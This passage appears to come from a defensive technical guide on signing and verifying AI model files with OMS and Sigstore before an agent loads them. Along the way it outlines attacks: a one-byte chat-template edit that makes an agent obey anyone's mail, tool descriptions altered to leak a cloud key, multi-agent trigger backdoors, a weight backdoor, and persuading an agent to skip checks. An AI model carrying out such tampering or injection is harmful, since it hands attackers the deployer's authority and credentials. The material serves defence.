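| DSSE envelope | payload, payloadType, signatures | The encoded statement, its type, and one or more signatures, each with the fields keyid and sig |
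| In-toto statement | _type, subject, predicateType, predicate | Statement version, the thing described, the kind of claim, and the claim |

Published descriptions differ on where the list of files goes. The README for version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's tool puts it in the subject. The programming documentation for the same version puts it in the predicate, as does Hsiang-Jen Li's *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* (2025). Ralph Bean, a Red Hat developer, writes in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named* that the subject is the root digest, which fits with putting the list in the predicate. The README probably describes an earlier design.

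The label for the type of claim has also changed. It now ends in "signature/v1.0", while an older package page, *A tool for signing and verifying ML models*, gives "model_signing/v1/model". A developer writing a checker should follow the OMS specification and decode a real signature file, because a checker built from an old description may reject valid signatures.

The list's position in the in-toto statement also affects security. General-purpose in-toto tools may check subjects one at a time, verifying only that a file's digest appears somewhere in the statement. Maruseac warned about this in *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects*, which added a test format that listed every file as a subject. Suppose a model comes with two adapters, one for drafting emails and one for deploying code, and an attacker swaps their names. Both digests are still in the list, so the tool accepts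 the model. It would also accept a model with a renamed or missing file.

A root digest as the subject detects the swap and the missing file, but it may not detect every renaming. The formula above doesn't include file names, so if an attacker renames chat_template.jinja to chat_template.old, the alphabetical order and *R* stay the same, but the loading program can no longer find the template. A checker therefore has to compare the complete list of files, including their names.

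### One altered byte

The chat template, one of Fernhill's three files, tests whether a message came from the operator and, if so, marks it as an instruction that the model should obey. An attacker changes one equals sign in that test to an exclamation mark, which turns "is" into "is not". The file stays the same size, but the template now marks everyone else's messages as operator instructions. Anyone who can write to the bank's shared mailbox can then direct the agent with the bank's authority.

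The digests are again invented and shortened:

| Item | Signed value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|
| chat_template.jinja | 41fa…c86e | 9d02…77b1 |
| model.safetensors | 7c1e…a904 | 7c1e…a904 |
| tokenizer.json | e05b…13d7 | e05b…13d7 |
| Root digest | b3c8…05ee | 2f6d…e914 |

The manifest's signature is still valid, but the template no longer matches its listed digest, so the check fails. Since the manifest lists the files separately, the bank can also see that the weights and tokenizer are intact. A single digest over the whole directory would show only that something had changed.

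Verification also fails if the signature file is damaged, even when the model is unchanged. Li's tutorial suggests testing this by deleting one character from the certificate data in model.sig.

### Signing after training and again at publication

Suppose Fernhill's training job finishes on Monday and the company publishes the model on Thursday. On Tuesday an employee alters the weights. If Fernhill signs only on Thursday, the release team will unknowingly sign the altered weights. CoSAI recommends early signing for this reason, and also advises adding another signature at publication.

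Google (2025) also favours signing during training, and estimates that this would prevent most of the compromises in its supply chain diagram, as long as someone verifies the model before every use, including when it reaches the hub and when a team selects it for deployment. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training job use keyless signing, in its own name or the developer's. The signing event goes into a transparency log, which the company can check for models that a rogue insider has signed in its name.

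Monday's signature rules out changes made after training ended, but not poisoned training data or the sabotage of an earlier checkpoint. It also doesn't show that Fernhill meant to release the model. Training systems produce many models that nobody should use, including failed experiments, and a consumer who trusted everything the training job signed would accept those too.

Thursday's signature shows that the release team approved these files, and it rules out later changes at the hub. It rules out Tuesday's tampering only if the team checked Monday's signature first. Release teams often add a template, a README or a second format of the weights, and a check of the whole directory against Monday's manifest would then fail. The team has to compare the files that appear in both manifests and account for each new one. The bank should normally require the publication signature, because only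 that signature records a decision to release.

Bean proposes that Hugging Face add its own signature to the files it receives, though it had no such feature when he wrote. This would expose later tampering in the hub's storage, but the hub would also sign a model that an attacker had altered before the upload.

### Container images, SPDX and C2PA

Fernhill could have packaged the model as a container image, the format many companies use to ship server software, and signed the image with existing tools. CoSAI accepts that this suits teams already using container systems such as Docker, but objects that most developers handle models as plain directories and that Notary, one of the main signing systems, doesn't scale to large models. It gives no measurements to support the claim about Notary.

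Red Hat objects that changing one small configuration file means signing and redistributing the whole package. OMS also needs a new signature after any change, so it saves only on the download. That saving is smaller than it sounds, because container registries store images in layers and can reuse the unchanged ones. Red Hat also argues that checking one large package means loading all of it into memory, but ordinary hash functions can read a file a little at a time.

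A company can also combine the two approaches. Bean recommends storing the model's files as layers in a container registry, with signatures and other claims as separate, linked objects, so that adding a claim doesn't change the image's digest. The securesign version of the tool can sign an image in a registry and check that files on a local disk match it.

SPDX and C2PA are alternatives for the manifest only. SPDX is an international standard for listing the components of software, and C2PA is a standard for recording where photographs and other media came from. CoSAI says either could hold the list of files, but both do more than a model signature needs. Its preference for OMS is unsurprising, because the paper's editors included Maruseac and an employee of NVIDIA, another partner in the OMS work. Still, the argument is reasonable for a format with a single purpose. A producer that already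 publishes an SPDX inventory can keep it and sign it as a separate claim about the same model.

CoSAI also considered putting the signature inside the model files, but decided against it because every model format would need its own extension, and new formats keep appearing. A detached signature works the same way for all of them. The drawback is that someone who copies only the weights leaves the signature behind, and the next consumer can't tell whether it got lost or an attacker removed it. A consumer that requires signatures should reject the model in both cases.

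### Several claims in one file

An OMS signature file currently holds one claim, the list of files. Maruseac said on OpenSSF's podcast that a model with a long history could therefore end up with a few files of weights and tens of files of signatures and claims. Version 2 is meant to combine these signatures and claims to avoid this.

Under Bean's proposal, Fernhill signs the model and adds its build record, and the hub adds its own signature. The bank's security team checks these and adds a statement that it has done so, and the bank's quality team adds its test results. Before the server starts the model, it checks for the claims from both teams. All the claims are in one text file, one per line. Each line is a complete Sigstore bundle, signed by whoever made the claim, and refers to the model by its root digest.

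Nobody signs the file as a whole, so an attacker can delete a line and all the others will still be valid. Maruseac described this as an unsolved problem, along with the fact that some tools won't support every kind of claim.

In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, Bean argues against fixing this by having the model signature cover the other claims, because each new claim would change the file and so break the signature. Companies that wanted to drop some of a producer's claims would also have to drop the producer's signature. Bean prefers to leave the matter to the consumer's policy. If the bank's server refuses to start any model without a test result signed by the quality team, deleting the line with that result only stops the model from running.

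This works for claims that the bank requires, but not for claims that report a problem with the model. Suppose a security team adds a warning that *fernhill-1* has a serious flaw. An attacker can delete the warning without failing the bank's policy check, because no sensible policy requires every model to have one. The bank could require a recent scan that found no problems, or keep its list of withdrawn models somewhere the attacker can't reach. Either seems safer than relying on the file to contain warnings.

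There is also some disagreement about what belongs in the model signature. Sigstore's README says that it may later include information from the model card, which describes a model and its intended use. Maruseac and colleagues likewise planned a section for optional notes when they launched OMS. Bean wants to limit the signature to the files and make everything else a separate claim. Bean's design seems better for facts that change, because Fernhill could publish a new test score without signing the weights again.

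Bean had written code for the combined file by December 2025. As he explains in *Implement append functionality for claims.jsonl attestations*, the code adds each new signature as a line at the end and, for compatibility, reads only the last line. Anyone able to add a line could therefore put a useless one at the end and make a good model fail its check. Maruseac wanted to be sure old and new versions would work together. Bean closed the proposal in April 2026 and moved the work into a related one, and in July the group was still discussing the format. Until that is settled, it is simplest to keep each claim in a separate file, which Bean agrees causes no problem for the model signature.

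### Skills, agent cards and tool manifests

The group also wants to sign other files that agents depend on. On the podcast, Maruseac listed datasets, skill files, agent cards and AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for coding agents. An agent card describes what an agent can do and how other programs can reach it. The signing library treats a model as a directory of files, so Maruseac expects to change almost nothing except the label that identifies the type of content signed.

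Like the chat template, these files need protection because their text can end up in the prompt. If an attacker alters a skill that tells the bank's agent how to deploy a fix, the agent may follow the altered instructions using the bank's cloud key. A signature from the skill's publisher would expose the change but, as with models, wouldn't help if the skill was malicious from the start. Signing a dataset has the same limit. Fernhill could check whether its training examples had changed since someone signed them, but not whether they were already poisoned by then.

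Agents also rely on tool manifests, which list the name, description and permitted inputs of each tool available to the agent. A tool manifest is separate from the manifest of a model's files. The agent program puts the list of tools in the prompt, and the model chooses a tool largely by its description.

There is evidence that attackers can exploit this. Arif and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Mo and colleagues, the Attractive Metadata Attack, in which carefully written descriptions influenced which tool or agent the system selected. They also describe an attack on multi-agent systems from their own earlier work. It combined a trigger in the user's message with a template hidden in a remote agent, and began only when the system sent the message to that agent. A signature on the model's files would have covered neither the tool descriptions nor the remote agent's template.

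A signed tool manifest would solve part of this problem. Suppose the bank approves a tool whose description reads "publishes a fix to the test server". Later, an intruder at the tool's supplier adds an instruction to include the bank's cloud key in every request. If the supplier signed the original manifest and the agent program checks the signature before building each prompt, the altered description will fail the check. Maruseac's list didn't include tool manifests, but a saved manifest is also a file, so the same method should work.

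This check would not stop the attack that Mo and colleagues studied, in which the attacker writes the misleading description in the first place, so the bank also needs a list of approved suppliers. Even an approved supplier's signature covers only the tool's description. If the tool runs on the supplier's machines, the supplier or an intruder can change what it does without changing the description. The bank should therefore give each tool only the access it needs, whether or not its manifest has a valid signature.

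## Choosing keys and identities

Once Fernhill has a manifest, it must choose what to sign it with. OpenSSF lists four options for OMS, all of which produce the same kind of signature file. They differ in what the bank must know to check a signature and in what a thief can do with a stolen key.

| Option | What the consumer needs beforehand | If the private key leaks | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
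| Bare key | The producer's public key | The thief can sign as the producer until every consumer drops the key | Small teams with a few known customers |
| Self-signed certificate | The exact certificate | Same as for a bare key | Tests, and models that stay inside one company |
| Certificate chain | The root certificate of an authority, and usually the signer's name | The thief can sign until consumers learn to reject that certificate, but the producer can get a new one under the same root | Companies that already run a certificate authority |
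| Keyless signing | The signer's identity, the login provider and Sigstore's root of trust | The key is useless within minutes, so thieves go after the login | Open-source producers and automated training jobs |

When a model is signed with a bare key, the bank must not rely on the copy of the public key in the signature file, because an attacker who signs an altered model will put their own public key there.

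A self-signed certificate is one that Fernhill issues to itself. It attaches a name to the key, but nobody else vouches for the name, and an attacker can make a certificate with the same name. Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage these certificates. A self-signed certificate seems to offer Fernhill little over a bare key, apart from compatibility with software that expects a certificate.

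In a certificate chain, Fernhill keeps a root key offline and uses it to certify the key that signs models. The bank stores only the root certificate, so Fernhill can change its signing key every year without its customers having to update anything. If Fernhill buys its certificate from a public authority instead, the bank also has to check that the certificate names Fernhill, because the same authority certifies many other companies. The verification command in NVIDIA's post takes a file of trusted certificates but no signer's name, so anyone using it should supply a root that belongs only to the producer.

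Fernhill can keep any of these long-lived keys in a hardware device that never releases them. This prevents copying, but an intruder on the signing machine may still be able to use the device. Sigstore's tool can read the device's PIN from a file, which is convenient for automated jobs but also makes the device easier for an intruder to use.

### Keyless signing step by step

Keyless signing removes the need for a long-lived key. Leaked keys are a valid concern, but the SolarWinds attack, which CoSAI cites in support of keyless signing, is a poor example of the damage they can do. The intruders had broken into the build server, and SolarWinds then signed the altered software itself, so a short-lived key would not have stopped them.

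Sigstore's *Security model* describes the process, which for Fernhill's release job would go like this:

1. The job asks its login provider, such as GitHub, for an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of which account or job is running. A person would log in through a browser instead.
2. The signing tool creates a key pair in memory. It never writes the private key to disk or sends it to Sigstore.
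3. The tool sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token, issues a short-lived certificate that ties the key to the job's identity, and publishes the certificate in a public log.
4. The tool signs the manifest with the private key.
5. The tool sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor records them with the time, and the tool puts the log entry in the signature file. Nobody needs the private key again.

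Suppose the certificate was valid from 14:00 to 14:10 on 3 June, and Rekor recorded the signature at 14:02. The bank checks it in December, when the certificate has been out of date for six months. That doesn't matter, because the test is whether

*t*(issued) ≤ *t*(logged) ≤ *t*(expired)

The bank also checks that the certificate came from Fulcio, that it names the identity and provider the bank expects, and that the signature matches the manifest. If somebody recovered the private key in July, any new signature would get a July log entry and fail the test.

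The test depends on Rekor's clock and on correct code. Sigstore acknowledges that Rekor's operator could forge a time within a short window, though signed records of the log make this difficult over longer periods. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore that gave anyone who stole one identity token permanent signing access. The flaw involved small-order keys, which are degenerate public keys for which a single signature can be valid for many different messages. Chainguard gives a remedy, and anyone who relies on keyless signatures should confirm that their software includes it.

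### What the transparency log adds

A thief with Fernhill's bare key can sign an altered model in private and give it to one victim. Fernhill may never find out. With keyless signing, the thief has to leave a public record, because the bank's software rejects a signature that has no log entry.

Rekor makes the record hard to alter by arranging its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, joins the digests in pairs and hashes those, and repeats this until one digest stands for the whole log. For four entries with digests *h*₁ to *h*₄, the result is

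*T* = H(H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄))

where H is the hash function. To prove that the third entry is in the log, Rekor supplies *h*₄ and H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂). Anyone can then recompute *T* and compare it with the value that Rekor signed. A log of a billion entries needs only about 30 digests for such a proof. If the operator changed or removed an old entry, *T* would no longer match the copies that other people had kept.

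None of this prevents a false signature. If an attacker takes over Fernhill's release account at two in the morning, they can sign an altered model and upload it. When the bank's server restarts at three, it finds a valid signature with a proper log entry and starts the agent. The log helps only when somebody at Fernhill reads it and asks why there was a release at that hour.

Someone at Fernhill has to watch the log, because customers don't know which releases the company intended. Sigstore leaves this job to signers and says that Fulcio does not do it for them. When version 1.1.1 of the signing tool came out, Sigstore was still developing a monitor that runs on GitHub. Fernhill needs a program that looks for its identities in the log, compares each entry with the company's list of releases, and alerts a person to any entry without a match. A producer that doesn't run such a program gets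 much less from keyless signing than the name "transparency log" suggests.

The log also publishes the signer's identity, which may be an employee's email address. Companies that object can run their own copy of Sigstore, which the tool supports. Their customers then need a settings file with that copy's keys, and outsiders may be unable to monitor the log.

### Signing by the producer or by the hub

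When Fernhill signs its own model, the bank has to trust Fernhill and, for keyless signing, the login provider and Sigstore, but not the hub. CoSAI claims that this "completely eliminated" the risk of a malicious hub altering the model. That is fair if customers check the signature, but the hub can still delete a model or offer an old version.

Many producers will not sign their models, so some hubs do it for them. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model hub. An author uploads a model in the usual way, and Kaggle signs it in the background with the author's Kaggle identity. Kaggle acts as the login provider and issues the identity token. Access controls determine which users may sign for an organisation, and Sigstore's log records every signing.

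The signature carries the author's name, but the consumer is trusting Kaggle, because Kaggle decides who owns the account, receives the files and produces the signature. An intruder who controlled those systems could sign a model as any author. The log would record the signature, so an author who monitored the log for their Kaggle identity could notice, but authors who leave signing to the hub are unlikely to do this.

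OpenSSF says that, as a result, users no longer have to guess whether a model came from "Meta" or from a spoofed account, but this is true only if Kaggle has checked that the account belongs to Meta. The case study also suggests that users "independently verify" signatures with a notebook hosted by Kaggle, which isn't an independent check for users who don't trust Kaggle. Its other suggestion, downloading the model and checking it with Sigstore's tool, is much better.

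Ordinary software registries have the same limit. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that a registry's signature shows that a file matches what somebody uploaded. This protects against a tampered mirror, but a release that a thief uploads with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

NVIDIA, by contrast, signs the models on its hub in its own name, just before publishing them. For models that NVIDIA trained, the producer and the hub are the same company. But the example in NVIDIA's post is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. That signature is evidence that NVIDIA published the files, not that Meta approved them. A bank that accepts them is trusting NVIDIA to have obtained the right model and done nothing harmful to it. NVIDIA says it optimises and packages models before signing them, so the files may differ from Meta's.

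Trusting NVIDIA may be reasonable, but the bank's policy should then name NVIDIA, not Meta, as the accepted signer. If the producer has signed the model, the bank should ask for that signature instead, because someone who breaks into the hub can't forge it.

### Where trust starts

Sigstore's tool can sign a model without any settings, but verification has "no sensible defaults", according to its README. Only the bank can decide whose signature to accept, and it must first obtain the right key or identity.

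NVIDIA's instructions tell users to download the model, its signature and the certificate from the same NVIDIA catalogue. An intruder who controlled the catalogue could replace all three with a matching set, and the tool would print "Verification succeeded". The check would still detect tampering by an intruder who could replace stored models but not the certificate. The instructions also advise users to compare the signing tool with a known digest, but give no such advice about the certificate.

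The remedy is to get the certificate once, by another route, and pin it. The bank could ask Fernhill to print the certificate's digest in the contract, or phone Fernhill on a number it already has and compare digests. The bank then stores the certificate with the verifier's settings and never downloads it again automatically. If Fernhill changes its root certificate, a person at the bank repeats the check.

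The bank should also store the pinned certificate somewhere the agent can't write to. If the certificate is in the code repository, which the agent can change, a tampered model that gets through once could replace the certificate so that later tampered models also pass verification.

With keyless signing, the bank pins an identity and a provider instead. For a job on GitHub, the identity is a string that names the project, the workflow file and the branch. The bank should require the whole string, since a rule that accepts anything containing "fernhill" would also accept an attacker's project called "fernhill-models". The bank should get the string directly from Fernhill, because an intruder can edit the model's page on the hub.

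The bank also needs Sigstore's root of trust, which lets its software verify Fulcio's certificates and Rekor's entries. Sigstore created the root at a public ceremony with five keyholders from different companies and universities. The software updates the root automatically, but the first copy comes with the tool, so NVIDIA's advice to check the tool's digest is worth following.

### Old versions and stolen keys

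An attacker can carry out a rollback attack by putting Fernhill's withdrawn version 1 back on the hub with its still-valid signature. A freeze attack is simpler. The attacker keeps showing customers the old list of releases so that they never learn of a new one.

The Update Framework (TUF), a design for distributing software updates, deals with both. Nesbitt explains that it divides signing among four roles, each with its own key or keys:

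| Role | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Root | Which keys are valid for the other roles |
| Targets | Which files exist, and their digests |
| Snapshot | Which version of these lists is current |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement that the snapshot is fresh |

Suppose Fernhill used TUF. In January its targets list contained version 1, and the snapshot was number 7. In June Fernhill replaced version 1 with version 2 and issued snapshot 8. If an attacker now restores everything from January, the bank's server rejects it because it has already received snapshot 8, and snapshot numbers only go up. A new server with no record of either snapshot also rejects it because January's timestamp statement has expired, and this expiry also defeats a freeze attack.

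Only the timestamp key has to be online, and someone who steals it can't add a model or change a digest. The thief could hide a new release by renewing the statement about an old snapshot, but only until that snapshot expires. To replace a stolen key, Fernhill signs a new list of valid keys with several offline root keys, which Nesbitt imagines in safes in different buildings. Customers' software then stops accepting the stolen key.

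OMS does neither job. The README for Sigstore's tool describes no expiry date for a model signature, no version counter and no check for revoked certificates. Sigstore uses TUF to protect its own keys, but this does not establish which version of *fernhill-1* is current.

Including a version number in the signed data would help a little. *Minisign 2 is here* (Denis, 2026) describes how Minisign, a small tool for signing files, does this with a signed comment that can hold a version or a date. The user can then see that a file is older than expected. Somebody still has to tell the user what to expect, which TUF automates.

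Sigstore uses short-lived certificates to avoid having to revoke keys, and this works well, but it doesn't invalidate bad signatures that already exist. If an attacker used Fernhill's login to sign an altered model, that signature will still pass verification in ten years because it was made while the certificate was valid. The bank has to block that model by its digest.

A stolen long-lived key is worse than a stolen login used for keyless signing. Without a trusted record of when each signature was made, the thief can backdate new signatures, and the bank can't tell them from Fernhill's old ones. The bank has to reject every signature made with that key, and Fernhill has to sign every model again with a new one. With keyless signing, the log's timestamps would let the bank reject only the signatures made while the attacker had the login.

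Until OMS has something better, the bank must rely on its version pin and its own list of withdrawn models. A producer with many customers could also publish its models' digests through TUF, alongside the OMS signatures. This takes considerable work, and for a producer with three customers, an email about the withdrawn version may be enough.

### Algorithms and key sizes

RSA, the oldest signature method in wide use, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In September 2026 Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the factors of an 896-bit number, found with the AI model Claude. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still thinks ordinary computers cannot break 2048-bit keys. Sigstore's tool mostly uses elliptic curves, though. The README's example creates a key on the curve P-256, and hardware keys must use P-256, P-384 or P-521. On 2 December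 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to check their systems for curves other than P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. New keys should use P-384 whether or not Valsorda is right, because it adds almost no burden for the producer.

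P-384 is only a stopgap, because a large enough quantum computer would break it too. Its replacement is ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature standard issued by NIST, which remains confident in it (NIST, 2026). The README for version 1.1.1 lists no post-quantum option. Denis objects that most post-quantum schemes are slow or have large keys or signatures, but a few extra kilobytes hardly matter beside a 140-gigabyte model. Replacing the old keys will be harder. A hardware device gives no protection if an attacker can forge signatures from the public key alone. Hurst points out that customers remain exposed for as long as they trust the old root, even if they have added the new one. The bank should make sure now that it can remove a pinned key from every server, as well as add a new one.

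## Checking the signature before an agent loads the model

Once the bank has a key or identity it trusts for Fernhill, it needs a program that checks every model before the agent can use it. tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026) describes companies that carefully verify their software packages and container images but load their models without checking them.

### The steps in order

1. Get the producer's certificate or identity by a trusted route, and store it where the agent can't change it.
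2. Download the model and its signature file into a directory that only the checking program can write to.
3. Check the signature on the manifest, and check that the signer is the one the bank expects for this model.
4. Compute the digest of every file in the directory.
5. Compare the results with the manifest, and reject the model if any file has changed, is missing or is not on the list.
6. Apply the bank's own rules, for example on versions, file formats and licences.
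7. Load the model.

The program checks the signature before the digests because anyone could have written the digests in an unverified manifest. Checking the signature first also lets the program reject a model from the wrong signer in milliseconds, without spending a minute hashing the model. CoSAI recommends the same order.

If *M* is the signed manifest and *D* is the directory on disk, the model passes only if

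names(*M*) = names(*D*), and H(*f*) = *M*(*f*) for every file *f*

A home-made script that checks only the files listed in the manifest can easily miss an extra file and accept the directory anyway.

*BadEngram* (2026) tested a check of this kind against a backdoor in a production model with an add-on memory, a lookup table whose contents the model mixes into its calculations. The attack changed only the six blocks of weights that do the mixing. The checker accepted the original model, rejected the altered one and identified the six changed blocks. Checking only the lookup table would have missed the attack.

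No program should load the model until all the checks have passed, mainly because pickle, a common Python format for saving models, can run code as the file loads (Dhekne, 2026, *Modelstamp*). Dhekne's tool also compares the installed software with a record made when the model was saved, because the same weights can behave differently under another version of a library. An OMS signature doesn't cover the installed software. However, the tool's optional protection for its records uses a shared secret, so anyone who can check a record can also forge one, which limits this protection to use within one organisation.

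### NVIDIA's published commands

NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* gives commands for models on its hub. With the names shortened, they are:

```
ngc registry model download-version $MODEL:$TAG --dest ./model
ngc registry model download-version-signature $MODEL:$TAG --dest ./signatures
model_signing verify certificate $MODEL_DIR \
    --signature $SIG_FILE \
    --certificate_chain cert.pem --allow_symlinks
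```

The first two commands fetch the model and its signature, and the third carries out steps 3 to 5. The bank should use its pinned certificate as cert.pem. The command in the older NVIDIA post leaves out the word "certificate". Sigstore's examples use that shorter form for keyless signatures, so the older command may fail on a current version of the tool.

The last option lets the tool follow symbolic links, which are entries in a directory that point to files stored elsewhere. The tool checks those files, but someone may be able to change them later without touching the model's directory. If the download contains no links, the bank should leave the option out.

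These commands don't cover step 6. The version in NVIDIA's example is tagged "bf16-tool-calling-fix", which suggests that an earlier version had trouble calling tools. If NVIDIA also signed the earlier version, it would pass the same command, so the script also needs the version pin discussed earlier.

An NVIDIA NIM container, which comes ready-made for serving models, downloads its own copy of the model and compares the files with checksums, but doesn't check the signature. The published commands download and verify a second copy, so they don't show that the copy the agent will use is genuine. The bank should either have the container load the verified directory or hash the container's copy and compare the hashes with the signed manifest.

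### Upload, download, admission and load

| Where the check happens | What it can catch | What can still change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to the hub | Tampering before the upload, and extra files | Files at the hub, in transit and at the consumer |
| After download | Tampering at the hub or in transit | Files in the consumer's own storage |
| Admission to a cluster | Container images that lack an accepted signature | Little, if the model is inside an image requested by digest; everything, if it is in a storage bucket |
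| Start-up of the server | Tampering in the consumer's storage | Files on a shared disk, until the server reads them |
| Load | Any change before the weights reach memory | The weights in memory |

CoSAI admits that checking the signature at the hub adds little for consumers, who should check it anyway. It does help the hub find faults in its own systems. Google also wants a check before anyone trains an existing model further.

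Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters of servers, starts programs in groups called pods. An admission controller examines each request for a new pod and can refuse it. Kubernetes (2023) describes controllers that check the signature on a container image before any server downloads the image. If the request names the image by its digest, the server can fetch only those exact bytes. But if the model is in a bucket, the request gives the controller only an address, so it can't determine which files are there.

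For models stored outside container images, Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an add-on that checks an OMS signature as a pod starts. It inserts an init container, a small program that must finish before the model server can start. If verification fails, the pod never runs. The add-on was an early test version when Sigstore announced it. Red Hat now packages version 1.3.1, but the add-on's README still calls it a proof of concept.

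When Kubernetes creates a pod, the add-on checks it only if it has a particular label. A developer who forgets the label gets an unchecked model and no warning. The bank would therefore need an admission rule that refuses any model server without the label.

The bank should check Fernhill's signature after download, the best time to find a problem and ask Fernhill about it. It should check again when the agent loads the model, because that leaves the least time for anything to change before the model runs. The second check can use the bank's own signature over the whole deployment.

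### The gap between check and use

Suppose the checking program hashes a 131 GB model in 66 seconds, starting with the small files, and the model server opens the files four seconds after the check succeeds. The chat template is one of the small files, so an intruder who can write to the disk has more than a minute to replace it after it has been checked. They can then restore the original once the server has read the altered version, so a later check finds nothing.

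If a model's files can be changed after the signature check but before the agent loads them, the system has what security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Kliukovkin notes this gap in the proposed KServe design, which stores the verified files on a disk that other programs in the same pod can access.

One remedy is to load the same bytes that the program hashed. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a loader that does this for the weights, tokenizer, settings and adapter. It reads each file into memory, checks its digest there and passes that copy to the model software without reopening the file. The test model had only 0.6 billion parameters. A 131 GB model would need a server with enough memory to hold it, or a loader that processes it in portions.

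Read-only storage is easier to set up. Kubernetes can attach a container image to a pod as a disk, and *KEP-4639* lists model weights among the intended uses. According to DevOpsCube's *How to Mount OCI Image as Volume in Kubernetes Pods*, the disk is read-only and the feature has been stable since version 1.36. Other programs in the pod can't change the files through that disk, but someone with full control of the server still could change them.

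Linux can also check data each time a program reads it. Tinfoil (2026) uses dm-verity, a Linux feature that arranges the digests of a disk's blocks in a Merkle tree, the structure that Sigstore's log uses. When the model server reads a block, Linux recomputes the digests from that block up to the root, and the read fails if the root doesn't match. A 131 GB model has about 32 million 4-kilobyte blocks, and the tree takes up about 1 GB.

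The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* describes a version for single files, which also makes each file read-only. An intruder may still be able to delete and replace the file, so the server has to compare the root digest with a trusted value when it opens the file.

Neither feature establishes who made the model. The bank would check Fernhill's OMS signature once, build the tree from the verified files, and sign the root digest with its own key. From then on, the server could start without hashing the whole model first.

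### A signed model refused for its licence

Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, built a cluster for an AI agent with no connection to the outside world. Models enter as container images, and Kyverno, a program that enforces rules on Kubernetes clusters, applies four tests to each:

- The image comes from the cluster's own registry, and the request names it by digest.
- The image has a signature from the operator's key.
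- The model has a bill of materials, a list of its components and their licences, signed with the same key.
- The bill gives the model's licence as Apache 2.0 or MIT.

The cluster refused one model that had a valid signature from the trusted key, because its bill of materials listed GPL version 3, which was not on the site's list of allowed licences. With only the first two tests, the cluster would have run it. Mikhalev tests the rules daily with one pod that should be admitted and six that should not, and checks that each of the six is refused for the right reason.

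The policy depends on the signer filling in the bill honestly, because the licence can't be determined from the weights. The published rule passes a model if any of its listed licences is allowed, so a bill that listed both the GPL and MIT would pass. That is correct if users may choose between the two licences, but not if both apply.

The bank can check file formats in the same way. CoSAI gives the example of a policy that bans pickle files, even though a signature doesn't indicate that pickle is unsafe. The bank's checker can read the file names in the verified manifest and refuse any with a pickle extension. Since a producer could give a pickle file another extension, the bank should also set the loading program to accept only formats that can't contain code.

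### When the check fails

If any step fails, the model should not load and the agent should not start. The tool in NVIDIA's commands reports failure with a non-zero exit status, a number that the start-up script has to read and act on. In a Linux shell, "verify && serve" starts the server only if the check passed, while "verify; serve" starts it whatever the result.

The bank can also withhold the mailbox password, repository token and cloud key from the agent until the signature check succeeds. If a mistake in the script lets an unverified model start, the model will have no credentials to misuse.

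A signature check can fail even when nobody has tampered with the model. IBM tells Granite users to check that git has downloaded the real weights, because git can leave small placeholder files in their place. The program can reasonably delete the copy and download the model once more. If the new copy also fails, the program should keep it for investigators, record which files didn't match, and alert a person. Meanwhile, fault reports can wait in the mailbox or go to staff.

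The signature is useless if, when the check fails, the agent loads an unsigned model to keep working. An attacker who can't forge Fernhill's signature can still easily make the check fail, by deleting the signature file or changing one byte of the README. If the bank's server then accepts unsigned models, the attacker can supply their own.

Falling back to an earlier verified model is much safer, as long as the bank still approves that version. Otherwise an attacker could damage version 2 to make the bank return to version 1, which has a known flaw.

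The checking system can also fail, and Kyverno's failurePolicy setting determines what happens when the cluster can't reach Kyverno. With "Ignore", the cluster admits pods unchecked, which ControlPlane's *Kyverno End User Threat Model Report 2026* (2026) puts first on its list of threats. Attested Delivery's *Enforce at Admission, Not by Convention* recommends combining "Deny", which blocks a pod that breaks a rule instead of only producing a warning, with "Fail", which blocks pods when the checker is broken. A Kyverno outage will then stop new agents from starting, so the bank should run more than one copy of Kyverno.

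### Agents that fetch or switch models

A check at start-up covers only the first model the agent loads. The bank's agent might use a small model to sort its mail and a large one to write code, or load a different adapter for each kind of task. A coding agent that can run commands could also download a model that nobody at the bank has heard of, perhaps because it read a recommendation in the shared mailbox.

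A separate loading service should check the signature instead of the agent, since whoever controls the agent's prompts may be able to persuade it to skip the check. The agent asks for a model by name, and the service looks up the approved version, verifies the files and loads them. The agent can't supply a download address, choose a signer or turn off a test. The bank should also block the agent from accessing model hubs and writing to the model store, since it could otherwise bypass the service.

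To avoid hashing a model at every switch, the service can record which models have passed verification. Kliukovkin warns that it must store each result under the model's digest, not its address, because the files at an address can change. The service also needs to keep the verified files on protected storage. Otherwise, someone could alter the files and the service would still rely on the old digest.

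The combination of adapter and model also needs checking. A genuine adapter can behave badly on a model it was not made for, and two parts that the bank approved separately may never have been tested together. The manifest in *BadEngram* ties a separately packaged memory to its model version. The Intel TDX loader checks that an adapter's names, dimensions and scaling match those the model requires. This catches a wrong or malformed adapter, but a malicious one could have the right dimensions. The bank's list should therefore name approved pairs of adapter and model.

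Sometimes the model files change without the agent choosing to switch. NIM containers come with several profiles, each of which downloads its files from a particular version in NVIDIA's registry, and a machine may be able to run only some of them. Moving the agent to a server with different graphics processors could therefore change the files it uses. NVIDIA tells users to check the start-up log for the active profile, but it is better to specify the profile in the settings and approve its files in advance.

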